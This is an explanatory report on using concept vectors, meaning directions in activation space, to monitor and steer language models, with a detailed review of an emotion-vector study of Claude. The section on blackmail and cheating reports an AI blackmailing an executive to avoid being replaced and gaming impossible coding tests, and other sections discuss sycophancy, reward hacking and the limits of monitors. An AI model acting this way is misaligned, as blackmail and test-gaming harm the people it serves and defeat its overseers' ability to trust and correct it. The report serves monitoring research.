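# Concept Vectors as a General Monitoring Tool for Language Models

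## What is a concept vector, and how does it monitor a model?

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers associate with a named concept, such as deception, urgency or sarcasm. While the model processes a text, a short calculation compares its activity with that direction and returns a number. A high number suggests that the concept is present in what the model is processing, even if no word in the text names it. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. It is appealing for monitoring because a model's output is an imperfect guide to the computation behind it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) points out that even the reasoning a model writes down does not always match its internal reasoning.

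In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed concept vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and said that a similar method could extract many other kinds of concepts. Whether it would work depends on what a concept vector is and how people compute one.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, and each list passes through the layers in order. Each layer computes something from the list, partly by fetching information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to the list, number by number. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this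 running total the residual stream. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, it has 5,376, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Geometrically, each such list is an arrow in a space with 5,376 dimensions, called the model's activation space.

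The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that if you rotated the whole stream, along with every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it, the model would behave the same way. So there is no reason to expect the 17th number, for example, to represent anything in particular. If concepts are represented in this space, a concept is more likely to correspond to a direction than to a single axis.

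### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. An early observation behind it came from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for single words: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one fixed arrow led from male to female. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the general version popular, in which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write it as a sum:

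h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each v is the direction of one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept at the current token. If activations have this form, monitoring a concept means recovering its α.

The number of directions k can exceed the number of dimensions, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. Since they are not exactly perpendicular, one active concept also produces small readings for many others, an effect called interference. A small reading on an unrelated text is therefore normal.

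In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Known counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, count against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it never covered the concept that failed. To avoid this problem, they propose tying every claim to a single model, layer, concept and dataset.

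The definition of the concept can matter as much as the model. In one study, a small network learned the board game Othello from records of play. A linear probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input) recovered whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Finding a direction for one concept is therefore weak evidence that another concept has one, or that the same concept has one under a different description.

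### Computing a vector and taking a reading

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects texts that express the concept and a contrast set of texts that do not, runs both through the model, and records one activation per text at a chosen layer, either from the last token or averaged over many tokens. Subtracting the average of the contrast set from the average of the concept texts gives the vector:

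v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean activation with the concept and μ₋ the mean without it. Whatever the two groups have in common, such as language or genre, cancels. Whatever separates them stays in the vector, including accidents of how someone wrote the texts. The contrast set is thus part of the definition. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, treat a concept and its opposite as a single unit for this reason: the same concept set against two different opposites can yield two different directions.

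A reading is the projection of a new activation h onto v. It comes in two common forms:

dot product: h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

cosine: (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The bars denote a vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot product grows with the length of the activation, while the cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors and lies between −1 and 1.

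In this example, an imaginary model's activations have just three numbers, and the concept is urgency. Texts 1 and 2 are urgent, and texts 3 and 4 are not. The activations average (3, 2, 3) for the urgent texts and (1, 1, 1) for the other two. The difference is v = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Text 5 was not used to compute v.

| Text | Activation | Dot product with v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
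| 1. "The kitchen is on fire, get out" | (4, 1, 3) | 15 | 0.98 |
| 2. "Call an ambulance, he has collapsed" | (2, 3, 3) | 13 | 0.92 |
| 3. "The library opens at nine" | (1, 2, 0) | 4 | 0.60 |
| 4. "The cat likes the windowsill" | (1, 0, 2) | 6 | 0.89 |
| 5. "Please send the form by tonight" | (0, 3, 4) | 11 | 0.73 |

The dot product averages 14 for the urgent texts and 5 for the calm ones, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 9.5. Text 5 scores 11 and counts as urgent. It doesn't count as urgent by cosine, because any cosine threshold that separates the first four texts must lie between 0.89 and 0.92, and text 5 scores only 0.73. The two measures disagree because text 5 has a long activation that points only partly along v. Neither measure is the correct one. Bajwa and Poesio score texts by dot product, while Scherbakov and colleagues use cosine.

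The calm texts also score 4 and 6 rather than 0. A raw projection has no natural zero, so a threshold has to be set using data.

### From a reading to an alarm

A concept vector with a threshold is the simplest kind of probe. To use it as a monitor, the operator takes the activation at the chosen layer as the model runs, computes the reading, and raises a flag when the reading passes the threshold. In a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this takes 5,376 multiplications per token, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the model.

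Suppose the urgency monitor scores nine new texts. The four urgent texts score 14, 12, 11 and 8, and the five calm ones score 10, 7, 6, 4 and 3. With the threshold at 9.5, the monitor flags three of the four urgent texts (a true positive rate of 75%) and one of the five calm ones (a false positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 7.5 catches every urgent text at the same false positive rate. Raising it to 10.5 removes the false positive but still misses one urgent text.

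Researchers often want a score that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept has a higher reading than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The nine texts form twenty pairs of one urgent and one calm text. The urgent text has the higher reading in all but one pair, where it reads 8 and the calm text reads 10, so the AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95.

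AUROC depends only on the order of the readings. Bajwa and Poesio give this as a reason to prefer it, since thresholds are not comparable between different ways of computing a probe, or between familiar and unfamiliar data. But it can also make a monitor look better than it is. If texts from a new source all read 5 points higher, perhaps because they are in another format, their order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.95. The calm texts now read 15, 12, 11, 9 and 8, so the old threshold of 9.5 flags three of the five. That is a false positive rate of 60%, which an operator who had seen only the AUROC would not have expected.

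### Reading and steering

The same vector can also serve to change what a model does. Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + c·v

Bajwa and Poesio scale their vectors so that adding one with c = 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average activation with it. In the toy model, adding v to the average calm activation, (1, 1, 1), gives the average urgent activation, (3, 2, 3). If the model then starts to write as though something were urgent, the direction affects its behaviour.

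A reading shows that the activation contains enough information to tell urgent texts from calm ones, but the later layers may not use that information. Lee and colleagues call the presence of the information representation formation and the model's use of it representation use, and argue that much of the literature conflates the two. A probe tests only formation, so testing use requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

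In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show that the information a probe reads can differ greatly from the information a model uses to answer. They took an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to break activations into many rarely active components, they ranked the components by how closely each aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. The two top-100 lists had only 12 components in common. Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high for the probe alone and 1% for 16 random ones. Yet the probe-only components moved the probe's reading far more than the shared ones did. The probe's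 direction as a whole does influence the model, but a good part of what drives the probe's reading has little to do with the answer.

A monitor can reliably detect a behaviour using a direction that is only correlated with it, as long as the correlation holds. A successful steering test is some evidence that the correlation isn't a coincidence of the test data, but it doesn't show that the vector measures only the intended concept. For example, steering with a vector that mixes urgency with short sentences could make the model's text more urgent and its sentences shorter.

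### What "model-agnostic" can mean

People who call the method model-agnostic may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The most modest claim is that the procedure can be repeated on different models. Scherbakov and colleagues ran the same collection of stories through six models from three families, with 32 to 42 layers, and computed a new set of vectors for each. Only the stories and the procedure were reused across models.

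A stronger claim is that the same vector can be used in another model. The freedom to rotate the residual stream makes this difficult. Suppose a second toy model behaves exactly like the first but stores its first two numbers in the opposite order. Text 1 is now (1, 4, 3) and text 5 is (3, 0, 4). The old vector (2, 1, 2) gives them 12 and 14, so the request for a form scores as more urgent than the fire. Rerunning the recipe gives (1, 2, 2), which restores the original readings of 15 and 11. Real models differ by much more than a swap, and often in the length of their activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that carrying a direction from one space to another requires an explicit map between them, even when both have the same number of dimensions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* avoids the problem by never moving vectors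 between models, not even between the base model (trained only to continue text) and its instruction-tuned version (trained further to act as an assistant).

The most demanding claim is that readings share one scale everywhere, so that 11 indicates as much urgency in one model as in another. Dot products don't satisfy this, because in a model whose activations are ten times as long, the recipe also returns a vector ten times as long. Text 5 then gets a reading of 1,100, and a threshold of 9.5 flags the text about the library's opening hours. Cosines remove the difference in length but don't guarantee a common scale. Even within a single model, the typical value and spread of the cosines may differ between concepts, so Scherbakov and colleagues standardise each concept's cosines against a reference set before comparing concepts.

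### Who can use the method

Computing a concept vector and monitoring with it both require access to the model's activations. Anyone with suitable hardware can record these if the model's weights are public. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models whose developers have released at least some of the details. But Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues note in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) that the interfaces to most widely deployed models expose, at best, the probabilities of output tokens, which are not enough to compute a concept vector. A closed model's developer can still run such a monitor, as can an outsider to whom the developer grants access.

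Developers have reasons to limit that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says the information auditors need is often what a company most wants to protect, and suggests vetting auditors or using cryptographic proofs to ease this conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so an outside researcher who doubts its emotion vectors cannot recompute them and has to repeat the method on an open model instead.

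## How were emotion vectors found in Claude?

Sofroniew and colleagues used the difference in means, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote the example texts and read them. Each of the 171 vectors corresponds to one English word or phrase, from "afraid" to "worthless". The list counts a broad range of words as emotions, including "sleepy", "stubborn" and "vigilant".

### Writing the stories

The researchers drew up 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, or two coworkers stuck in an elevator for three hours. The model wrote twelve stories of about a paragraph each for every combination of topic and emotion, giving 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

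Pairing every topic with every emotion helps keep the subject matter out of the vectors. If the model had chosen its own plots, most of the "grief-stricken" stories might have involved funerals, and the resulting vector would have partly represented funerals. Because a topic such as the fence appears equally often in angry and serene stories, subtracting the averages cancels it.

The researchers prompted the model to write stories that conveyed each emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, without ever using the emotion word or a direct synonym. This guards against a vector that merely detects a word, but it also pushes the stories towards stock gestures. In the published samples, characters wipe their hands on their jeans in stories for "nervous", "guilty" and "desperate". A vector could respond to such gestures as well as to the emotion behind them.

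Because the model wrote the stories itself, they reflect what it associates with each emotion. The researchers checked 300 stories, ten for each of thirty emotions, but did not report how many passed. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had the same version of Claude write a new collection from the same prompt. Hollowell also read 300 stories, of which 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none contained the banned word.

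### From stories to vectors

The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. Within each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because the opening words often don't yet reveal what the character feels. They then averaged over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions:

vₑ = μₑ − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₁₇₁) / 171

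Here μₑ is the average activation for emotion e. The contrast set is the whole list of emotions, so the subtraction removes both the stories' shared style and whatever the 171 emotions have in common. The vectors add up to zero, so a reading for "afraid" compares fear with the average emotion on the list, not with the absence of emotion.

The readings still responded at times to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers had a set of neutral dialogues written between a person and an AI assistant. The prompt ruled out any hint of feeling, including pleasantries such as "Great question!". They then applied principal component analysis to the model's activations on these dialogues. This method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept enough directions to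 explain 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − … − (v · uₘ)uₘ

Each u is one of these directions, scaled to length 1. The reasoning is that the biggest differences between emotionless texts, perhaps between code and prose, cannot be due to emotion, so an emotion vector should ignore them. In the toy model, if neutral texts differed mainly in their second number, this step would turn the urgency vector (2, 1, 2) into (2, 0, 2). The step can also remove part of the concept if a direction that separates neutral texts happens to carry some of it. In Claude, the step made little difference. It smoothed some of the token-to-token fluctuation, and the main findings held without it.

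The last choice is which layer to read. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic has not disclosed the total number of layers. Early layers mostly reflect the connotations of the current word, and later layers combine those connotations with context. In early layers, the readings at the emotion word were similar whether a statement said that someone was feeling the emotion or that they were not, so a monitor reading those layers would mistake "I'm not angry" for anger. By the late layers, the reading for the negated statements had fallen almost to zero.

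### Do the vectors respond to emotion?

The researchers first ran the vectors over large collections of other text, including parts of The Pile (a public training dataset) and logs of chatbot conversations, and looked at the passages with the strongest readings. These passages illustrated the right emotions, but they were selected examples, and the researchers did not report how often a high reading was correct. The token where a reading peaks can also be misleading. When Hollowell repeated the exercise in Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, the top passages generally fitted the emotion, but for 90 of the 171 vectors the token with the strongest reading was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word.

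Another check requires no text. A language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get scores for the next token, and multiplying an emotion vector by the same matrix shows which tokens the vector promotes. The "desperate" vector promoted "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "guilty" vector promoted "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". This evidence is stronger because the prompt had banned the emotion words from the stories, so the vectors can't have picked up the link from those words appearing in them.

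The researchers also wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog died that morning. In another, someone unemployed for 18 months has just received an eviction notice. The researchers took readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply, and the vector for the implied emotion generally gave a high reading. All twelve messages also raised the "loving" reading, even the one about a coworker who stole credit. The researchers suggest this reflects the empathetic reply the model is about to give.

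The most convincing test varies only the dose in the user's message, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe to dangerous. Sofroniew and colleagues report in their summary for general readers that the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls as the dose increases. Since the other words stay the same, the change must come from what the dose means in context, though this doesn't show that the reading measures how much fear is present. In a variant, the user feels great, has no pain left and asks for more Tylenol. The "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, but only in the later layers. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood.

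The vectors might also carry bits of plot from the stories. To test this, the researchers steered the model with twelve of the vectors while it answered the question "What just happened?" at the start of a conversation. In nearly every case, the model replied that it had no context, sometimes in a tone that suited the emotion. It did not invent events from the stories.

Even when the vectors respond correctly, their cosine values are small. In one later experiment, the average over a set of prompts was between −0.05 and 0.05 for all 171 emotions. An operator would therefore have to compare each value with that vector's usual range.

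### How the vectors are arranged

Similar emotions have vectors that point in similar directions, as they should if the vectors represent emotions. Fear is close to anxiety and joy is close to excitement, while joy and sadness point in partly opposite directions. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups by computer, most of the groups made intuitive sense, though the largest included "terrified" along with "amazed" and "awestruck".

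They also ran a principal component analysis on the emotion vectors. The first axis, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance, runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, positions on the first axis correlated with valence at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. In some layers, though, arousal was spread over the second and third axes.

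Sofroniew and colleagues call this a sanity check and don't find it surprising, because they think a much simpler model, or even the emotion words alone, might produce a similar arrangement. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the vectors capture anything deeper than word meaning. Hollowell and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also recovered the valence axis in three open models, so it is at least not unique to Claude.

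### Preferences

To test whether the model uses the emotion vectors, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating that summarises a chess player's wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

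They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words that described the activity. The "blissful" reading correlated with Elo at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. Both correlations are strong, but 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variance. The activity the model preferred most, admitting when it is uncertain or might be wrong, had a "blissful" reading of 0.004. Working on something boring had a higher reading, 0.023, but ranked 44th.

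For the steering test, the researchers split the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector to the activations on the tokens of each activity in one half. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer (a strength of 0.5). Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, those shifts would change an even chance of winning to 77% and 15%, respectively. The researchers tried 35 vectors, and those whose readings had better predicted preference also changed it more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

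Steering at strength 0.5 may distort how the model interprets an activity, so some of the shift in Elo may come from that distortion. When the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, steering with the "blissful" vector at strength 0.3 made it call the activity delightful and heartwarming, and at 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud. An emotion's correlation with preference also depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is (r = 0.76). The experiment is therefore good evidence that a general pleasantness in the activations affects the model's choices, but weaker evidence that 171 separate concepts do.

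The readings predicted preference about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. So the best layer for reading a concept may not be one where the model uses it.

### Blackmail and cheating

The best-known results concern misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. In another, the model must write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which requires an impossible speed. It can admit that it can't pass them all or cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The table gives the rates of blackmail and cheating with steering at strength 0.05, a tenth of the strength used in the preference study.

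| Behaviour | Vector | Steering against it | No steering | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | "desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | "calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on the program | "desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the program | "calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The blackmail figures come from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognises the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Increasing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70% across seven impossible programming tasks.

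Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so an emotion's unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the blackmail. In a sycophancy test, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model agree too readily with users, and steering away from them made it harsh.

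The "desperate" vector could make the model cheat without any sign of emotion in what it wrote, so anyone who read only the text would have missed the cause. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore suggest tracking such vectors during training or deployment as an early warning, and think that one general signal might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours.

The steering results show that pushing the model along a direction changes its behaviour. They don't show that a monitor would work, because a monitor has to recognise when the model behaves that way without being pushed. The researchers have some evidence on this from six versions of the blackmail prompt, each run fifty times. "Desperate" readings were higher on the versions that led to more blackmail. But the reading on a prompt is the same for all fifty runs, so it can't be used to distinguish the runs that end in blackmail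 from those that don't. Readings taken during the replies showed a similar pattern, which the researchers describe as imperfect.

False alarms are also likely. The "desperate" reading rose when the model noticed how much of its token budget it had used in a coding session, and when it urged a suicidal user to call a crisis line. The researchers did not set a threshold or report a false positive rate.

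### Whose emotion is it?

According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant at the current token for predicting the text that comes next, so a high "desperate" score may not describe Claude. In the blackmail scenario, the score jumps when the model reads an email in which the desperate executive begs a colleague to keep his secret. It is high again later, when the model, as the email assistant, reasons that it has only minutes left. It drops when the model goes on to answer a routine email.

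The researchers tested this with eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. Readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with readings at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). The colon readings predicted the emotional content of the reply better than the readings on the user's message did (0.87 against 0.59). Colon readings therefore reflect the model's upcoming reply more than the user's emotion.

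The vectors also aren't specific to the assistant. The researchers used dialogues between a human and an AI to compute separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. The two kinds were nearly perpendicular. But the vector for the current speaker's anger, for example, was much the same whether the human or the AI was speaking, and also when the speakers had ordinary names.

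The researchers also looked for a lasting signal that would show a character's mood at every token, even while the character talks about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues and stories in which characters express, hide or don't mention one of 15 emotions. On held-out examples, it picked the right emotion 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings had little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training texts. A lasting state may still exist in a form that a single direction can't capture, or the model may look up the relevant emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

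A monitor that used only the story-based vectors could miss anger that someone is hiding. The researchers computed further vectors from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, and these had little in common with the story-based vectors for the same emotions. The new vectors activated on denials such as "I am not angry". While the model drafted its politely worded blackmail email, activation was low for the story-based "angry" vector and high for the hidden-anger vector. Steering with the hidden-anger vector had little effect on blackmail, so the researchers interpret the new vectors as representing the act of deflecting an emotion.

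An operator monitoring the assistant therefore has to separate its tokens from the user's and from any documents it reads. Even then, a high reading may reflect the emotion of a character in a story the assistant is writing. A low reading now doesn't mean an earlier emotion has stopped influencing the model, which can still draw on the earlier tokens.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the label "functional emotions", which the Anthropic researchers use for emotion-like behaviour without claiming that the model feels anything. They argue that human emotions have variable patterns in the brain and reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors are consistent and only influence the output. To them, the vectors look more like representations of what emotion words mean. They inferred the lack of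 reorganisation from the network's fixed structure and did not measure it. What a transformer attends to changes with its activations, so an experiment could test their claim. The dispute matters little for monitoring, which requires a consistent representation of a concept, because Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude has one.

### Limitations and the claim about other concepts

The study covers one model, and its authors expect the details to vary with a model's family, size and training. They assume that each emotion is a direction, which may not capture blended emotions or which character has an emotion. Stories written to order may also favour stereotypical or explicit displays of emotion. Hollowell quotes the authors as saying they cannot be certain that the vectors "capture all or only the emotion concepts we intend". They released neither their code nor their stories, so nobody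 outside Anthropic can check whether the vectors reflect incidental features of the stories.

The researchers do not suggest that the model represents emotions more strongly than, say, hunger or physical soreness. They chose to study emotions because these often seem to influence how the model behaves as an assistant.

The researchers expect that the method could extend to other concepts, but every vector in the study concerns an emotion. Parts of the method also depend on the concepts being emotions. The stories need a character who can feel the concept, the subtraction needs a large family of related concepts, and the clean-up needs texts that are free of all of them. For deception or sarcasm, it is less obvious what the related concepts or a neutral text would be.

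## Does the recipe work for concepts other than emotions?

Researchers have computed vectors for more than a thousand other concepts, most of them character traits, values and kinds of behaviour. To avoid the parts of the recipe that depend on emotions, some had the model act out a trait and then act without it. Others kept the stories but wrote them in pairs, so that each concept needed one opposite instead of a large family of related concepts.

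### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the acting approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025), before the emotion study. A persona vector is a concept vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The procedure needs only the trait's name and a short description. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the steps:

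1. A strong language model reads the description and writes pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The researchers average its activations over the tokens of each answer and take the difference in means between the two kinds of answer.
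4. They do this at several layers and keep the vector that steers the model most strongly.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trait "evil" with a question about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet. Because models don't always follow the system prompt, another model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that don't match the prompt.

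Chen and colleagues tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in models that included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their work the model itself shows the trait, whereas in the emotion study Claude read stories about characters who felt something. The model's own behavior is closer to what a monitor of an assistant has to detect. They showed that a reading of the vector at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait, before the model has written any of it.

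Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, measured how well such readings follow a trait. They rebuilt the pipeline in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for a tool that previews a custom chatbot's personality. For each of eight traits, they generated 400 answers by pairing ten system prompts with forty questions. They then had another model write 25 new system prompts per trait, requesting the trait at levels from 1 to 5, and took a reading at the end of each prompt. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the readings explained by the requested level.

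| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Karny and colleagues included three traits for safety reasons, and two of them, sycophancy and hallucination, did worse than formality and humour. They suggest that hallucination is hard to produce consistently on demand, so its example answers vary more. Even the high figures come from an easy test, because they compare the readings with the system prompt's instructions rather than the chatbot's later behaviour. The researchers also chose the layer that gave the best average R² on these same prompts. Short system prompts gave larger readings than long ones with the same meaning, which would make it harder to set a threshold.

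*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports a stronger separation over whole conversations. It used 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma-2-27B-it, in which the users had contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic, and differed more sharply than real users usually would. The model took on the user's style, as measured by readings on trait directions, which differed by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations between the contrasting groups.

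### Traits that a model won't act out

Researchers have since applied the procedure to much longer lists of traits and roles. *PERSONA* (2026) covers ten traits, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions used in psychology. Three judge models from different organisations all rated the traits as stronger when steering increased. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lu and colleagues computed vectors for more than 275 roles, from engineer to trickster.

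Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested steering on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if the model did not already show it strongly and steering raised its score by at least 10 points out of 100. They found 28 steerable traits in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. The models already showed most of the other traits, such as patience and resourcefulness, so steering could not raise those scores much. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the vectors could detect traits, so a vector that failed their steering test might still detect its trait.

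The acting approach could not produce a vector for "evil" from the original gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to play the part whenever the word appeared in its system prompt, so there were no evil answers to average. The vector came instead from a version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Because the approach only works if the model plays the part, it is most likely to fail for the behaviours that developers train models to refuse.

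The model also needs some skill for the recipe to work. Base models don't follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex and rephrased the questions as situations Alex might face. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, this produced working vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining, but the vector for humour barely worked even at the end.

Another difficulty is that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model has adopted, as *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found. Researchers usually compute vectors from the default assistant, so the readings may become less accurate when the model drifts into another role, which is when an operator would most want them.

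### Why each concept needs an opposite

Stories avoid the problem of refusal because the model only has to read about the behaviour. In October 2026, Scherbakov and colleagues used stories again in a much larger test of 1,036 concepts. Their main change was to the contrast set. For each concept, they subtract the average of stories about one named opposite, which they call the antagonist, instead of the average of all 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues had used.

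They argue for this with the example of calm. Most of the other emotions on a typical list are unpleasant, so the difference between calm and their average is mainly a difference in pleasantness. The resulting vector measures how good or bad a feeling is more than how calm or anxious it is.

A toy model with two numbers per activation, one for pleasantness and one for arousal, shows the effect:

| Emotion | Pleasantness | Arousal |
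|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | −2 |
| Anxious | −1 | 2 |
| Sad | −3 | −3 |
| Guilty | −2 | −2 |

The last three emotions average (−2, −1), so calm minus that average is (3, −1). (Including calm in the average, as the emotion study did, would shorten the vector without changing its direction.) An excited text with the activation (3, 3) has a dot product of 6 with this vector, while the calm activation scores only 5, so the monitor would rate the excited text as calmer than the calm one. Subtracting only the anxious activation gives (2, −4), with which calm scores 10 and excitement −6.

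The calm vector also depends on which other emotions are on the list. If the list had contained excitement (3, 3) and surprise (1, 4) instead of sadness and guilt, the average of the others would have been (1, 3) and the calm vector would have been (0, −5), which has no pleasantness component. Using a named opposite removes this dependence.

The second argument is that if a model writes the calm and angry stories separately, they may differ in plot or tone as well as emotion, even when the topics match. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore start both stories in a pair from the same setup, with the same characters. They consider this more thorough than removing directions found in neutral texts, which they think reduces such differences but doesn't eliminate them.

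Pairing also has drawbacks. It ties each vector to one particular opposite, and it doesn't guarantee that pleasantness is removed, since calm is more pleasant than fear as well as less agitated. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the calm end of their calm–fear vector and asked whether the future would be better or worse, it replied that it was "excited to share" its optimism. That is only one example, but the largest component shared by the 1,036 vectors is also a contrast between good and bad.

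A more serious problem for monitoring is that every story shows either the concept or its opposite. A vector for honesty against deception separates honest characters from deceptive ones, but most of what a deployed model reads and writes involves neither. The stories don't show where a cooking recipe or a train timetable would fall between the two.

### One pair from start to finish

One pair contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits how its work is scored instead of doing the task. A person supplies only a sentence or two of guidance, which language models help to draft. The guidance for this pair distinguishes an agent that works earnestly towards the objective and solves the problem from one that earns credit by gaming the reward system and only appears to solve it.

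A language model then invents setups and writes two stories of 200 to 400 words from each. In an example invented for this report, a warehouse robot earns a point for every shelf its camera records as tidy. The robot sorts the shelves in the first story and points the camera at the same tidy shelf all day in the second. The robot, the warehouse and the camera appear in both stories, so they largely cancel in the subtraction.

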